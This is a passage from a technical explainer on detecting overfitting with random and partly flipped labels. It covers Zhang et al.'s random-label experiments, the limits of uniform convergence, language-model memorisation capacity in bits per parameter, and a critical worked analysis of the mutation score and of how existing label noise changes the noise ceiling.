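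The p-value becomes even less informative about overfitting as the dataset grows, because even a slight real pattern eventually becomes significant. If the best cut gets 55% of 100 points right, about 61% of permutations will do at least as well. If it gets 55% of 10,000 points right, a permutation has less than a one in 10²¹ chance of doing as well, although the model is hardly more useful.

### When every labelling fits perfectly

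A large p-value can be misleading too. The power of a test is its chance of detecting a pattern that is really there, and a permutation test on training accuracy has no power if the learner fits every labelling perfectly. Nearest neighbour gets all eight points right for each of the 70 arrangements in the first example, so its p-value is 70/70 = 1, even if the real labels are perfectly sorted. Using m random permutations instead gives (1 + m)/(1 + m) = 1 for any m, because every permuted score ties with the real one. Large neural networks often have the same problem because they can fit random labels perfectly.

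A score close to the maximum also weakens the test. In the experiment with rotated digits, the convolutional network scored 98.51% with no rotation, so a real cue could add at most 1.49 points. With a rotation of five degrees it scored 98.88%, and the p-value was 0.7280 even though the two groups of digits did differ. A small vision transformer scored 97.23% with a rotation of 45 degrees, with a p-value of 0.3360. Wadduwage and colleagues suggest that this network relied on the identity of the digits instead of the rotation. That may be right, but a high p-value would also be unsurprising if the network could learn most splits of the digits almost perfectly.

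The solution is to replace training accuracy with a score that memorisation cannot raise. Golland and Fischl (2003) used permutation tests on classification performance measured on held-out data to find out whether two groups of medical scans really differed. Cross-validation provides such a score without permanently setting any examples aside. If we leave out each of the 100 correctly labelled points in turn and predict it from the rest, nearest neighbour gets about 99% right with the true labels and about 50% with permuted ones, so the test regains its power. But ten-fold cross-validation with 999 permutations requires training the learner 10,000 times.

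## What neural networks that fit random labels did to the test

Both methods described so far fail for a learner that can fit any labelling perfectly, such as nearest neighbour. In 2016 Zhang, Bengio and colleagues found that standard image-recognition networks can do this too, even though they generalise well.

### The 2016 experiments

They trained several networks on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, including the small Inception network, a small AlexNet (an older convolutional network) and two multilayer perceptrons (plain networks with one or three hidden layers of 512 units). They redrew every label at random and kept the learning rate and other settings from the runs on true labels. None of the runs in this table used weight decay or data augmentation.

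| Network | Parameters | Training accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy after training on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 100% | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | 100% | 99.82% | 76.07% |
| Perceptron, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 100% | 100% | 52.39% |
| Perceptron, one hidden layer | 1.21 million | 100% | 99.34% | 50.51% |

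The networks' random-label scores differ by less than a point, but their test accuracies differ by 35 points. A tester who ranked the networks by how well they fit random labels would learn almost nothing about their generalisation gaps.

Fitting random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting true labels. The training loss took longer to start falling, but then it fell quickly. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a full-size Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels without any tuning for the new task.

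Zhang and colleagues also altered the images, first shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way, then shuffling each image differently, and finally replacing the images with random noise. The networks still reached zero training error. They started to converge sooner on noise images than on real photographs with random labels, perhaps because noise images differ more from each other than photographs of the same class do.

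In another set of runs, each label was replaced with a random one with a set probability, which ranged from 0 to 1 across the runs. Training accuracy was 100% at every level, while test error rose steadily to 90%, the error rate of random guessing. At intermediate levels, the networks learned what was left of the real pattern and memorised the labels that didn't fit it.

The usual guards against overfitting made less difference than one might expect. With weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and dropout (switching off random units during training), the ImageNet network still fitted 91.18% of random labels. On CIFAR-10, weight decay stopped AlexNet from fitting random labels, but not Inception or the perceptrons. With true labels, removing all the guards lowered ImageNet test accuracy from 77.84% to 59.80%, far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. Zhang and colleagues concluded that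 these guards help but are unlikely to be the main reason that networks generalise. However, their published random-label results do not include runs with data augmentation, which requires the network to give many altered copies of an image the same arbitrary label. A tester whose real training uses augmentation should therefore keep it on for the random-label run.

They also proved that a network with one hidden layer needs only 2n + d weights to fit any labels on n distinct inputs of d numbers each. The proof projects the inputs onto a line so that each lands at a different point, and gives each input a hidden unit that switches on just before it. Working along the line, one can then set each unit's output weight to correct the prediction for its own input without changing the predictions for earlier inputs. For 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, cropped to 2,352 numbers each, this takes 102,352 weights,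 less than a tenth of the number in the smallest network in the table. The theorem does not guarantee that ordinary training will find such weights, but the experiments show that training can find weights that fit random labels.

### What the result refutes

These results put the Rademacher complexity of such networks at about 1, so the bound is correct but useless for the Inception network, whose test error was about 14%. (The bound is for two classes, but Zhang and colleagues note that the same observations hold for related two-class problems.)

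The same problem affects any measure that ignores the labels. Inception's generalisation gap was far larger after training on random labels than on true ones, but its number of parameters, VC dimension and Rademacher complexity were the same in both cases, so none of them can explain the difference. Uniform stability can't explain it either, because it doesn't depend on the actual labels. It measures how much the learner's output changes, in the worst case, when one training example is replaced.

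The result does not rule out measures based on what the learner does with real labels. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues study bounds that depend on how much information the trained model contains about its particular training examples, given the algorithm and the data distribution. A network trained on true labels could contain much less of this information than the same network trained on random ones.

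Zhang and colleagues found a counterexample to another measure that had seemed promising, the size of the weights. They used a kernel method, which has a direct formula for the smallest-norm solution that fits every training label exactly. On MNIST, this solution had a test error of only 1.2%, with no guard against overfitting. Preprocessing the images with a wavelet transform halved the error to 0.6%, although the norm of the solution rose from about 220 to 390.

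### Restricting the class to models that training reaches

Restricting the class to the models that gradient descent actually reaches might make the bound much smaller, but Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) argue in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* that even this can fail. Uniform convergence, the general technique behind the Rademacher bound, limits the gap between training and true error for every model in a class at once.

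They first trained five-layer networks on different amounts of MNIST data, updating the weights after every image. Their fitted trends imply that ten times as much data cuts the test error by almost two thirds but makes two published bounds nearly five times as large.

They then proved that uniform convergence fails for a simple linear classifier. Each input has a short signal part, which depends only on the label, and a long noise part made of D random numbers. With labels y of −1 or +1, the signal is 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m and m is the number of training examples. Each noise number comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 32/D. The learner adds up all the training inputs, each multiplied by its label, and uses the total as its weights. For a new input with noise z, the score is

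4y + w·z,

where w is the noise part of the weights. The prediction is correct if the score has the same sign as y.

Suppose there are 1,000 training examples and 1,024,000 noise numbers per input. For a new input, w·z has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1, so it outweighs the signal of 4 only about three times in 100,000. For a training input, w contains that input's own noise, which adds about 32 in favour of its label. The total is then about 36, so training accuracy is 100%.

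If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training input and leave the signals and labels unchanged, the noise contributes about −32 instead. The total is then about −28, so the classifier misclassifies every one of these inputs. The reversed dataset was as likely to occur as the original because the noise distribution is symmetric.

A uniform convergence bound can exclude a small share of datasets, but they must be the same datasets for every model. Here each model has its own bad dataset, and there are far too many of these to exclude them all. The bound must therefore cover a model that has almost no true error but gets every example in some dataset wrong, a gap of nearly 1 between the two error rates. This remains true even if the class is restricted to models that the learner actually produces, all of which have tiny test errors.

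Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a two-layer neural network trained to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lay on. The network did well on random test points, but when they moved every training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, it misclassified the new set completely.

Both tasks are artificial. The argument also applies only to two-sided bounds, which limit how far training error can be from true error in either direction, and it does not rule out that such bounds work for learners with explicit regularisation, such as weight decay. The argument therefore shows that uniform convergence can fail even for the narrowest useful class, but not that it fails for every practical network. Nagarajan (2021), in *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, later estimated generalisation from unlabelled data instead, which avoids extra labelling but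 still requires inputs from outside the training set.

### When memorising noise does little harm

The linear classifier would also score 100% on random labels, because each training input's own noise still contributes 32 in favour of whatever label it has. It can even memorise wrong labels with little loss of accuracy on new inputs, which is known as benign overfitting. Nagarajan and Kolter kept all the labels correct, but suppose 10% of the 1,000 training labels are wrong. The wrong labels reduce the signal from 4 to 3.2. A mislabelled training input still gets 32 in favour of its wrong label and only 3.2 against it, so the classifier reproduces every wrong label. On new inputs, the noise still has a standard deviation of about 1, so it outweighs the signal only about seven times in 10,000.

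Memorising wrong labels does more harm to nearest neighbour on a line than to the classifier in the linear example, because each wrong label sets the prediction for a stretch of the line where new points will fall. The linear classifier memorises labels using a million noise directions, and a new input is very unlikely to line up with what it stored there.

Real networks are probably somewhere in between. In the CIFAR-10 runs, test error rose steadily with the share of labels redrawn, so the noise did some harm. But part of that rise would have happened without any memorisation, because redrawing labels also leaves fewer correct ones to learn from.

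### What a network learns from random labels

A network that memorises random labels can also learn something that speeds up later training. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) trained VGG16, a convolutional network, on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels, then on 25,000 different images with either real labels or new random ones. In some settings, it learned the second set faster than a fresh network did. They rescaled the weights between the two stages, so larger weights alone do not explain the speed-up.

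Maennel and colleagues traced much of the benefit to the first layer. The principal components of a dataset are the directions in which it varies most. After training on random labels, the first-layer weights had nearly the same principal components as small patches of the images. They proved that this alignment occurs on average when the inputs follow a normal distribution centred on zero. Neither the random labels nor the random starting weights favour any direction, so any structure in the trained weights has to come from the inputs. In a small network, drawing new first-layer weights at random with the same variances and correlations as the trained weights recovered almost all of the speed-up, even though the new weights contained no memorised labels.

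In other settings, with a different scale of starting weights and a different number of random classes, the earlier training slowed later learning. Units in the later layers had become so specialised that many stopped responding to almost all images after the switch to new data, which reduced the network's usable capacity. Widening a layer from 64 to 1,024 units reduced the harm. Final test accuracy on real labels was lower than for a fresh network in both the faster and the slower example, even though the earlier training had sped up learning in one of them.

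A high score on random labels is still evidence of memorisation, because knowing how the images vary does not help a network guess a random label. But a network already trained on one set of random labels may fit the next set faster or slower than a fresh one would.

### Measuring the capacity of language models

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the ones before it, so each token acts as a label. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, adapted the random-label idea by training models on strings of random tokens. Each string had 64 tokens, drawn uniformly from 2,048 possibilities. One token therefore carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits of information, and a string carries 704. If a trained model gives a string x the probability p(x), then a compression program using the model needs about −log₂ p(x) bits to store it.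 The number of memorised bits is the saving,

704 − (−log₂ p(x)).

For example, a model that gives each correct token a probability of one half needs 64 bits to encode the string and has memorised 640 bits. No string helps to predict another, so all the saving comes from memorisation.

They trained small GPT-2-style models, with about 100,000 to 20 million parameters, for a million steps on datasets of different sizes. The total number of bits memorised rose with dataset size and then levelled off, and they took the highest total as the model's capacity. A model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at 25.1 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 complete strings. Average capacity was 3.51 bits per parameter when the models stored numbers in 16 bits and 3.83 when they used 32 bits, so doubling the precision added only 9%. These figures are lower bounds, because training may not find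 the best way to store the strings.

By this measure, the CIFAR-10 test was easy. Fifty thousand random labels from ten classes contain about 166,000 bits, or 0.1 bits per parameter of the small Inception network. The architectures are too different for a precise comparison, but a network with anything like this capacity could memorise many more labels.

Later estimates vary with the model, the data and the length of training. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured 3.95 bits per parameter when they retrained all the weights of a small language model, close to the earlier 32-bit figure. LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a frozen model, stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter. Measurements after 16,000 steps were 14% to 34% lower than after 256,000, so a short run can underestimate capacity. *How Much Information Can We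 Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) similarly reports that models trained on facts stored about 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit after 100 times.

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured a capacity of only about 0.785 bits per parameter in small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) trained on random labels. Their models had to predict one label for each four-token input rather than every token in a long string. No single number of bits per parameter therefore applies to every network, so a tester has to measure the capacity of each learner.

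A model that has room to memorise its training data may not do so. Song and Ye also trained their transformers on division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock face. Some models had enough estimated capacity to memorise the whole training set, but their accuracy on held-out problems rose without delay. Larger models fitted the training problems first and solved held-out ones only later, a pattern called grokking. Grokking appeared at roughly the model size where fitting an equal amount of random-label information became faster than learning to divide, although the two sizes differed by a consistent offset.

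The time needed to fit random labels may thus be informative even when every network reaches 100% accuracy on them. In Song and Ye's experiments, this time depended mainly on how much of the model's capacity the labels filled. Their fitted formula gives about 37 passes through the data when the labels fill a tenth of capacity, and about 3,100 when they fill half. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) likewise reports that larger models memorise random sequences faster, and that large enough ones can do so after a single exposure.

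Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorised individual passages until their capacity was full. As the dataset grew beyond that point, memorisation fell and the models began to learn patterns that carried over to new text. If 3.6 bits per parameter held at larger scales, a model with 8 billion parameters could store about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues cite a model of that size trained on about 7 terabytes of text. It could have memorised only a small part of that text, but could easily store a fine-tuning dataset of a few thousand examples.

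Tan and colleagues measured how much of this room fine-tuning uses. They trained an adapter with 2.2 million parameters on 2,000 addition problems, which raised accuracy on new problems from 77% to about 95%. Even at 2 bits per parameter, the adapter could have held more than 4 million bits, but it stored only about 193 bits specific to its training examples. The underlying model could already do most of the sums and the adapter saw each problem only three times, so other tasks could well lead to more memorisation. To get the 193-bit figure, Tan and colleagues had to compare the training problems with 2,000 held-out ones.

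## Flipping part of the labels: the accuracy–noise curve and the mutation score

Scrambling every label shows whether a learner can memorise, but not whether it would memorise when there is a real pattern to learn. If the tester flips only some of the labels, most of the real pattern remains, and the learner can either follow it or memorise the flipped labels.

Suppose a learner on the line of 100 points first finds the best single cut. If the cut gets at least 70 labels right, the learner keeps it; otherwise it stores all 100 labels in a lookup table. When the tester redraws every label, the best cut gets only 57 or 58 right, so the learner uses the table and scores 100%, and this test can't distinguish it from a plain lookup table. But if the tester flips just 20 of the true labels, the best cut still gets about 80 right, so the learner keeps it and scores about 80%, while the plain lookup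 table scores 100%.

Some neural networks behave similarly. *To grok or not to grok* (2023) studies networks that learn modular addition from partly corrupted labels. With weight decay or dropout, the networks often got every test problem right and memorised none of the corrupted examples. Their training accuracy levelled off near the share of uncorrupted labels, so with 20% corruption it would be about 80%. Without either, networks could score close to 100% on both the corrupted training set and the test set, which means they had learned the rule and also memorised the corrupted examples.

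The CIFAR-10 networks that Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained in 2016 reached 100% training accuracy whatever share of the labels was random. For networks like these, flipping some of the labels reveals no more than scrambling all of them.

### Groh's limit on training accuracy

If all the original labels are correct and the tester flips a share η of them, a model that predicts every correct label has a training accuracy of 1 − η, called the noise ceiling. The ceiling is lower if some labels were already wrong. Groh's *Overfitting Detection of Deep Neural Networks without a Hold Out Set* uses it as a criterion for overfitting, so training accuracy should not exceed the share of correct labels. For example, if the tester flips 200 of 1,000 correct labels and the model still scores 90%, it must have reproduced at least 100 of the false labels.

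The ceiling is higher for redrawn labels. Redrawing 20% of them gives an average ceiling of 90% with two classes and 82% with ten.

A model can slightly exceed the ceiling without harmful overfitting. When 20 of the 100 points on the line have flipped labels, the best cut sometimes shifts slightly to fit flipped points near the boundary, and its training accuracy averages between 80% and 81%. A tester therefore needs to allow some margin, especially with small datasets.

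A model can also memorise many wrong labels without exceeding the ceiling. If it predicts 70 of the 80 correct labels and 10 of the 20 flipped ones, it scores exactly 80%, the same as a model that found the rule and memorised nothing. The tester knows which labels were flipped and can tell the two models apart by scoring those examples separately.

### The slope of the accuracy–noise curve

Zhang, Barr and colleagues (2019), in *Perturbed Model Validation*, flip 5% of the labels in each class, then 10%, and so on up to 50%, retraining the learner each time. They plot training accuracy against the flip rate to get the accuracy–noise curve, then fit a straight line to it and use the line's steepness as their score.

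A learner that finds the true rule and ignores the flips loses one percentage point of training accuracy for every percentage point of labels flipped, so its slope is −1. A lookup table always scores 100%, so its slope is 0. A learner that always guesses the same class also has a slope of 0 if the two classes are equally common. A flat curve can therefore come from a learner that is too flexible or one that is too simple. The curve's height distinguishes them, because the lookup table stays at 100% and the constant guess at 50%.

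Zhang and colleagues tried this on small artificial datasets from a tutorial, where each example is a point on a plane. In one dataset, the two classes form interleaving half-circles. A support vector machine (SVM) with a curved boundary had a slope of 0.87, and a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, had a slope of 0.10. Their accuracies under ten-fold cross-validation were much closer, at 100% and 95%.

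Zhang and colleagues also trained decision trees with no limit on depth. A decision tree classifies an example through a series of yes-or-no questions, and with no limit it can keep splitting until it has isolated every training example. On three datasets, these trees scored 100% at every flip rate, so the slope was always 0. Cross-validation gave gaps between training and test accuracy of 6.8, 18.8 and 24.2 percentage points. These gaps show how much accuracy each tree loses on new data, which the slope does not, though they argue that it's hard to tell from the gaps how serious the overfitting is.

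The slope can also mislead when one class dominates. If 90% of emails are genuine and the tester flips a share η of each class, the share labelled "not spam" becomes 0.9 − 0.8η. A filter that always answers "not spam" then has a slope of 0.8, almost as steep as a perfect learner's.

Zhang and colleagues use the Rademacher bound to justify the slope, but they mistakenly treat the complexity as equal to the expected accuracy when half the labels are flipped. That accuracy is actually (1 + R̂)/2, where R̂ is the complexity. For a single cut on the line, for example, the accuracy is about 0.57 and the complexity is about 0.15. The slope is still steeper when accuracy on the original labels is higher and complexity is lower, but it gives complexity half the weight that the bound does.

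Zhang and colleagues designed the method for relatively inflexible learners and excluded deep learning from its main purpose, but they also tried it on a small neural network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s. The slope was steepest with 40 hidden units, although the test error fell again at 90. Between 200 and 600 units, the slope kept falling while test accuracy stayed flat. They read this as a sign that the slope shows the degree of overfitting better than test accuracy does, but flat test accuracy could equally mean that the extra capacity did no harm.

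Using ten flip rates means retraining the learner ten times, which may be more than necessary. On a dataset of positions from the game Connect-4, choosing the tree depth by the slope gave a depth of 16 with ten flip rates and 15 with two.

### Deriving the mutation score

Zhang and colleagues later replaced the slope with a score that needs only one flip rate. They call the method Mutation Validation, after mutation testing in software engineering, where a tester inserts deliberate faults into a program to see if its tests catch them. Here the flipped labels are the faults. The version published in *Neurocomputing* in 2023 defines the mutation score as

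m = (1 − 2η)A + B − C + η.

The learner trains once on the original labels and once on the flipped ones. A is the flipped-data model's accuracy on the original labels, B is the original model's accuracy on those labels, and C is the flipped-data model's accuracy on the flipped labels. All three are measured on the training examples.

With two classes, we can derive the formula by asking what C would be if the model had not memorised any flips. Suppose a model predicts a share A of the original labels correctly, and its errors have nothing to do with which labels the tester flipped. It then matches a flipped-set label in two ways. Either it predicts the original label and the tester left that label alone, or it predicts the other label and the tester flipped it. Its accuracy on the flipped set is therefore

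(1 − η)A + η(1 − A) = (1 − 2η)A + η.

If the actual accuracy C is higher than this, the model has fitted some of the flips. Subtracting the excess from the original training accuracy gives

m = B − [C − (1 − 2η)A − η],

which is the mutation score. It is the original training accuracy minus a penalty for memorising flips.

The penalty is easier to interpret if we separate the flipped and unflipped examples. Let u be the share of unflipped examples for which the flipped-data model predicts the original label, and v the same share for flipped examples. Then A = (1 − η)u + ηv and C = (1 − η)u + η(1 − v). Substituting these into the formula gives

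m = B − 2η(1 − η)(u − v).

A model unaffected by the flips predicts the original label equally often in both groups, so u = v and there is no penalty. A model that reproduces every label it was given has u = 1 and v = 0, which gives the maximum penalty, 0.32 at η = 0.2.

Zhang and colleagues derive the same formula differently. They start with an equation for accuracy over the whole data distribution, which includes the rate at which error rises as labels are flipped, and replace every quantity in it with its value on the training set. The original equation is exact for two classes, but the replacement is not, because a model can memorise which training labels the tester flipped but can't do this for new data. They say m measures how well a learner fits the available data and is not meant to approximate accuracy on new data, although they expect the two to be close for a large enough training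 set.

With more than two classes, the tester replaces each chosen label with the next one in a list. The formula treats every wrong prediction as if it were that next class, which inflates the scores of weak learners. If ten classes are equally common, a model that always predicts the same class has an accuracy of 0.10 but a mutation score of 0.26.

### Three learners with clean labels

Suppose that all the original labels are correct, there are two equally common classes, and the tester flips 20% of each.

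| Learner | A | B | C | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the rule and ignores the flips | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Memorises every label | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Always guesses the same class | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The memoriser scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 1 − 1 + 0.2 = 0.68. This is also the lowest possible score for a two-class learner that fits its original training set perfectly and predicts original labels at least as often for unflipped examples as for flipped ones. Scores between 0.68 and 1 can therefore come from partial memorisation, but also from a simple learner that memorises nothing and gets some of the original labels wrong. To tell which, the tester has to look at B as well as m.

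The score has the same problem with unequal classes as the slope. The filter that always answers "not spam" has A = B = 0.90 and C = 0.74, so m is 0.90. Flipping the same share of each class spreads the flips evenly, but it doesn't stop this useless filter from scoring 0.90. Zhang and colleagues are therefore wrong to write that it guarantees that the method is not affected by class imbalance. The tester should compare m with the score of a constant guess.

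### How much the flip rate matters

Zhang and colleagues also claim that the choice of η has little effect on m. They tested rates from 0.1 to 0.5 and found almost identical scores for most of their datasets. The exceptions were the three smallest, each with about 300 examples or fewer, where higher flip rates gave lower scores. They suggest that flips may have more influence on very small datasets.

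The formula gives a more specific explanation. A learner that ignores the flips keeps the same score at every rate. For a pure memoriser, A is 1 − η and both B and C are 1, so

m = (1 − 2η)(1 − η) + η = 1 − 2η + 2η².

The table compares this with a simple learner that gets 75% of the original labels right and memorises nothing.

| Flip rate η | Pure memoriser | Simple learner, 75% accurate |
|---|---|---|
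| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The memoriser ranks above the simple learner when the flip rate η is less than about 0.15, and ranks lower at higher rates. So the flip rate can change which learner the test selects. It also changes what any fixed threshold means. Zhang and colleagues give 0.8 as an example of a score below which the fit is faulty, but at η = 0.1 a pure memoriser scores 0.82 and passes.

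The claim therefore holds for learners that mostly resist the flips, but fails for the memorising learners that the test is meant to catch. The near-constant scores on the larger datasets suggest that the learners there mostly resisted the flips. Zhang and colleagues found that the flip rate did not change the recommended tree depth even on their smallest dataset, the 150 Iris flowers, so the rankings may often be stable in practice. Testers should still report η alongside m and not compare scores from different flip rates.

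At η = 0.5 with two classes, the term containing A disappears and m becomes B + 0.5 − C, which is B − R̂/2 if the learner always finds the best fit, so this version has the same weakness as full scrambling. A lower flip rate keeps more of the pattern but lowers the maximum penalty. At η = 0.05 the penalty is at most 0.095, which could be hard to distinguish from random variation in a small dataset.

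### Choosing models on artificial data

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 18 datasets, six artificial and 12 real, with eight learning algorithms and a flip rate of 0.2. They tested model selection on the artificial datasets, where the shape of the true pattern is known. The three shapes were half-circles, a circle inside a ring, and two groups that a straight line can separate, each with and without added noise. Each training set had 100 points, and they measured test accuracy on another 2,000.

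The scores for the circle without noise show how the method differs from the usual ones.

| Learner | Mutation score | Cross-validation accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM with a straight boundary | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| SVM with a curved boundary | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian process | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Decision tree | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Random forest | 0.71 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
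| AdaBoost | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Naive Bayes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

(A Gaussian process predicts from nearby examples with a smooth function, and AdaBoost combines many simple rules into a weighted vote.)

These scores are close to the worked cases. The straight-boundary SVM can't represent a circle, and its 0.53 is near the 0.50 of a constant guess. The decision tree's 0.69 is close to the 0.68 of a pure memoriser. Across the six artificial datasets, decision trees scored between 0.67 and 0.74. They could be up to ten splits deep, which is enough to isolate many of the 100 points individually.

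But the tree classified essentially all of the 2,000 new points correctly when it was trained on the original labels. Its low mutation score shows that it would have followed wrong labels if there had been any, not that it generalised badly from the clean ones. Nearest neighbour on the line also has a low score and a tiny gap.

For each dataset, Zhang and colleagues took the models with the top two scores under each method and checked how many matched the models they considered right. This hit rate was 92% for the mutation score, 53% for cross-validation and 55% for test accuracy.

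They decided which models were right partly by looking at the decision boundaries, the lines where a model's prediction changes from one class to the other, and partly from common knowledge about which algorithms suit which patterns. They counted the decision tree as wrong for the circle, despite its perfect test accuracy, because it draws its boundary with horizontal and vertical lines and so surrounds the circle with a jagged box. Someone who wants accurate predictions on similar data has no reason to reject the tree. By this definition of the right model, almost half of the recommendations based on test accuracy are wrong, even though test accuracy directly measures performance on new data.

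A boundary with the right shape may still be preferable because it is often simpler and easier to explain, and may be more reliable outside the region that the training points cover. Zhang and colleagues recommend the method especially where simplicity, interpretability or resistance to tampered labels matters. The hit rate is reasonable evidence that the score tends to be higher for models with such boundaries, but weak evidence that choosing models by the score leads to better predictions.

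Ties explain much of the difference in hit rates. Each of the six datasets had two right models, making 12 in total. Choosing by mutation score gave 12 recommendations, of which 11 were right. Choosing by test accuracy also found 11 of the right models, but it gave 20 recommendations because so many models had nearly the same score. Cross-validation gave 17 recommendations, nine of them right. The mutation score therefore did better than test accuracy only because it separated models that test accuracy ranked as equal.

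The results also depend on individual judgements. Zhang and colleagues counted the Gaussian process as right for the half-circles but wrong for the circle, where its test accuracy was 100% without noise and the highest of any model with noise. If they had counted it as right for both, the hit rates for cross-validation and test accuracy would each rise to about 65%. The mutation score would still be ahead, but the exact size of its lead means little with only six artificial datasets.

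### Tuning a learner's flexibility

For a single type of learner, the mutation score should rise as the learner becomes flexible enough to capture the pattern, then fall as it starts to memorise. Zhang and colleagues found this in six of eight real datasets when they increased a decision tree's maximum depth. Cross-validation accuracy usually levelled off at about the depth where the mutation score peaked, but fell much less in deeper trees.

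The score was also lower for SVMs whose settings allowed very detailed boundaries around individual examples, even where cross-validation accuracy stayed high. Zhang and colleagues interpret a high test accuracy with a low mutation score as a sign that a simpler learner could predict about as well. That was true for the circle, where naive Bayes matched the tree's test accuracy and had a perfect mutation score. It isn't guaranteed, because a low score shows only that this learner follows flipped labels, not how accurate a more resistant learner would be.

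Zhang and colleagues' own dropout experiments provide the clearest evidence against their interpretation. On CIFAR-10, selecting by mutation score gave a dropout rate of 0.4 in all ten runs, while selecting by test accuracy gave 0.2 in all ten. They point to a large jump in capacity between the two settings and suggest that the best rate lies between them. Checking whether the signal follows the generalisation gap more widely requires a comparison across many networks, such as the test of 16 image networks in *Measuring Overfitting in Convolutional Neural Networks using Adversarial Perturbations and Label Noise*.

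The mutation score's recommendations were much more stable than those of cross-validation. Zhang and colleagues chose a tree depth ten times for each of five small datasets. On a car-evaluation dataset, the mutation score gave a depth of 7 every time, while cross-validation gave depths from 11 to 19. Averaged over the five datasets, the variance of the recommended depth was 0.2 for the mutation score and 4.0 for cross-validation. The 0.2 is an average of rounded figures, and calculating it from the individual recommendations gives about 0.4, still far below 4.0.

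Part of this stability is to be expected, because the mutation score has a sharper peak than cross-validation accuracy. Once the tree is deep enough, cross-validation accuracy hardly changes between depths, so chance differences in how the data are split decide which depth scores highest. But a method can be stable and still recommend the wrong setting. Zhang and colleagues did not set aside test data for these small datasets, so the results can't show whether a tree of depth 7 makes better predictions for new cars than one of depth 13.

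### Data size and cost

The same learner can have a low mutation score on a small dataset and a high one on a large dataset. Zhang and colleagues found that, for trees of a given depth, scores tended to rise with the number of training examples. On the artificial datasets, the score kept rising with more data even after test accuracy had stopped improving.

For example, a tree of depth 9 can sort examples into at most 2⁹ = 512 groups, and it gives every example in a group the same prediction. With the 569 examples in the breast-cancer dataset, the groups can average little more than one example each, so the tree can reproduce many of the flipped labels individually. With the 32,561 training examples in the census dataset, the average group would have about 64 examples, and the unflipped labels usually outvote the flipped ones. This probably explains why the score stayed high for deep trees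 only on the census data and another large dataset, on bank marketing. A developer with a low score can therefore try collecting more data as well as using a simpler learner.

Mutation Validation requires two training runs on the full dataset, one with the original labels and one with the flipped labels. If the developer was going to train on all the data anyway, the method adds only one run. On three image datasets, Zhang and colleagues report that it took an average of 5.9 minutes, compared with 11.7 for three-fold cross-validation and 3.9 for a single run with 20% of the data held out. For small datasets and simple learners, it took about as long as cross-validation.

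The time saved on image data may be smaller than it seems. Two runs on all the data process as many examples as three runs on two-thirds of it, so training alone should take about as long. The reported 5.9 minutes is also less than twice the time of the single run on 80% of the data, even though the method needs two runs on all of it. The published timings don't explain this difference. A developer who repeats the flips several times to average out chance would lose any time saved, but could still train on every example.

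## How existing label noise and training choices change the reading

The calculations for partly flipped labels assumed that every original label was correct. Most real training sets contain some mistakes, which lower the noise ceiling and change what the slope and the mutation score mean. The result also depends on how long the learner trains, because many networks learn the main pattern well before they memorise wrong labels.

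### The noise ceiling when some labels are already wrong

Suppose there are two classes, a share ρ of the original labels is wrong, and both the original mistakes and the tester's flips fall at random. After flipping, a label is wrong in two cases. Either it was already wrong and the tester left it alone, which has probability ρ(1 − η), or it was right and the tester flipped it, which has probability η(1 − ρ). Flipping a wrong label makes it right. The share of wrong labels is therefore ρ + η − 2ρη, and the noise ceiling is

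1 − (ρ + η − 2ρη).

If 250 of 1,000 emails are mislabelled and a tester flips 200 labels at random, on average 50 flips correct wrong labels and 150 create new ones. That leaves 350 wrong labels, so a model that reproduces none of them can have a training accuracy of at most 65%. A tester who assumed that the original labels were clean would use Groh's limit of 1 − η, or 80%. A model with a training accuracy of 75% is under that limit, although it must have reproduced at least 100 of the 350 wrong labels.

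Existing label noise also changes the slope. The ceiling equals (1 − ρ) − (1 − 2ρ)η, so a learner that finds the true rule and memorises nothing has a slope of magnitude 1 − 2ρ instead of 1. With ρ = 0.25, the magnitude is 0.5, the same as for a learner that memorises half of the flips in a clean dataset.

This assumes that a learner can find the true rule from noisy labels. *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (Olmin and Lindsten, 2022) shows why it often can. If an email has probability g of being spam and its label is flipped with probability ρ, the noisy label is "spam" with probability (1 − 2ρ)g + ρ. For g = 0.9 and ρ = 0.25 this is 0.7, so "spam" is still the better guess. The more likely class stays more likely whenever ρ is below one half, even if ρ varies from input to input. In one example, a small network trained with early stopping and a flip probability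 of 0.2 classified 98.4% of clean test points correctly, compared with 99.2% after training on clean labels. But its predicted probabilities were less certain, and Olmin and Lindsten prove that the ideal model of the noisy labels gives unreliable probabilities for the true labels.

### When the mutation score prefers a memoriser

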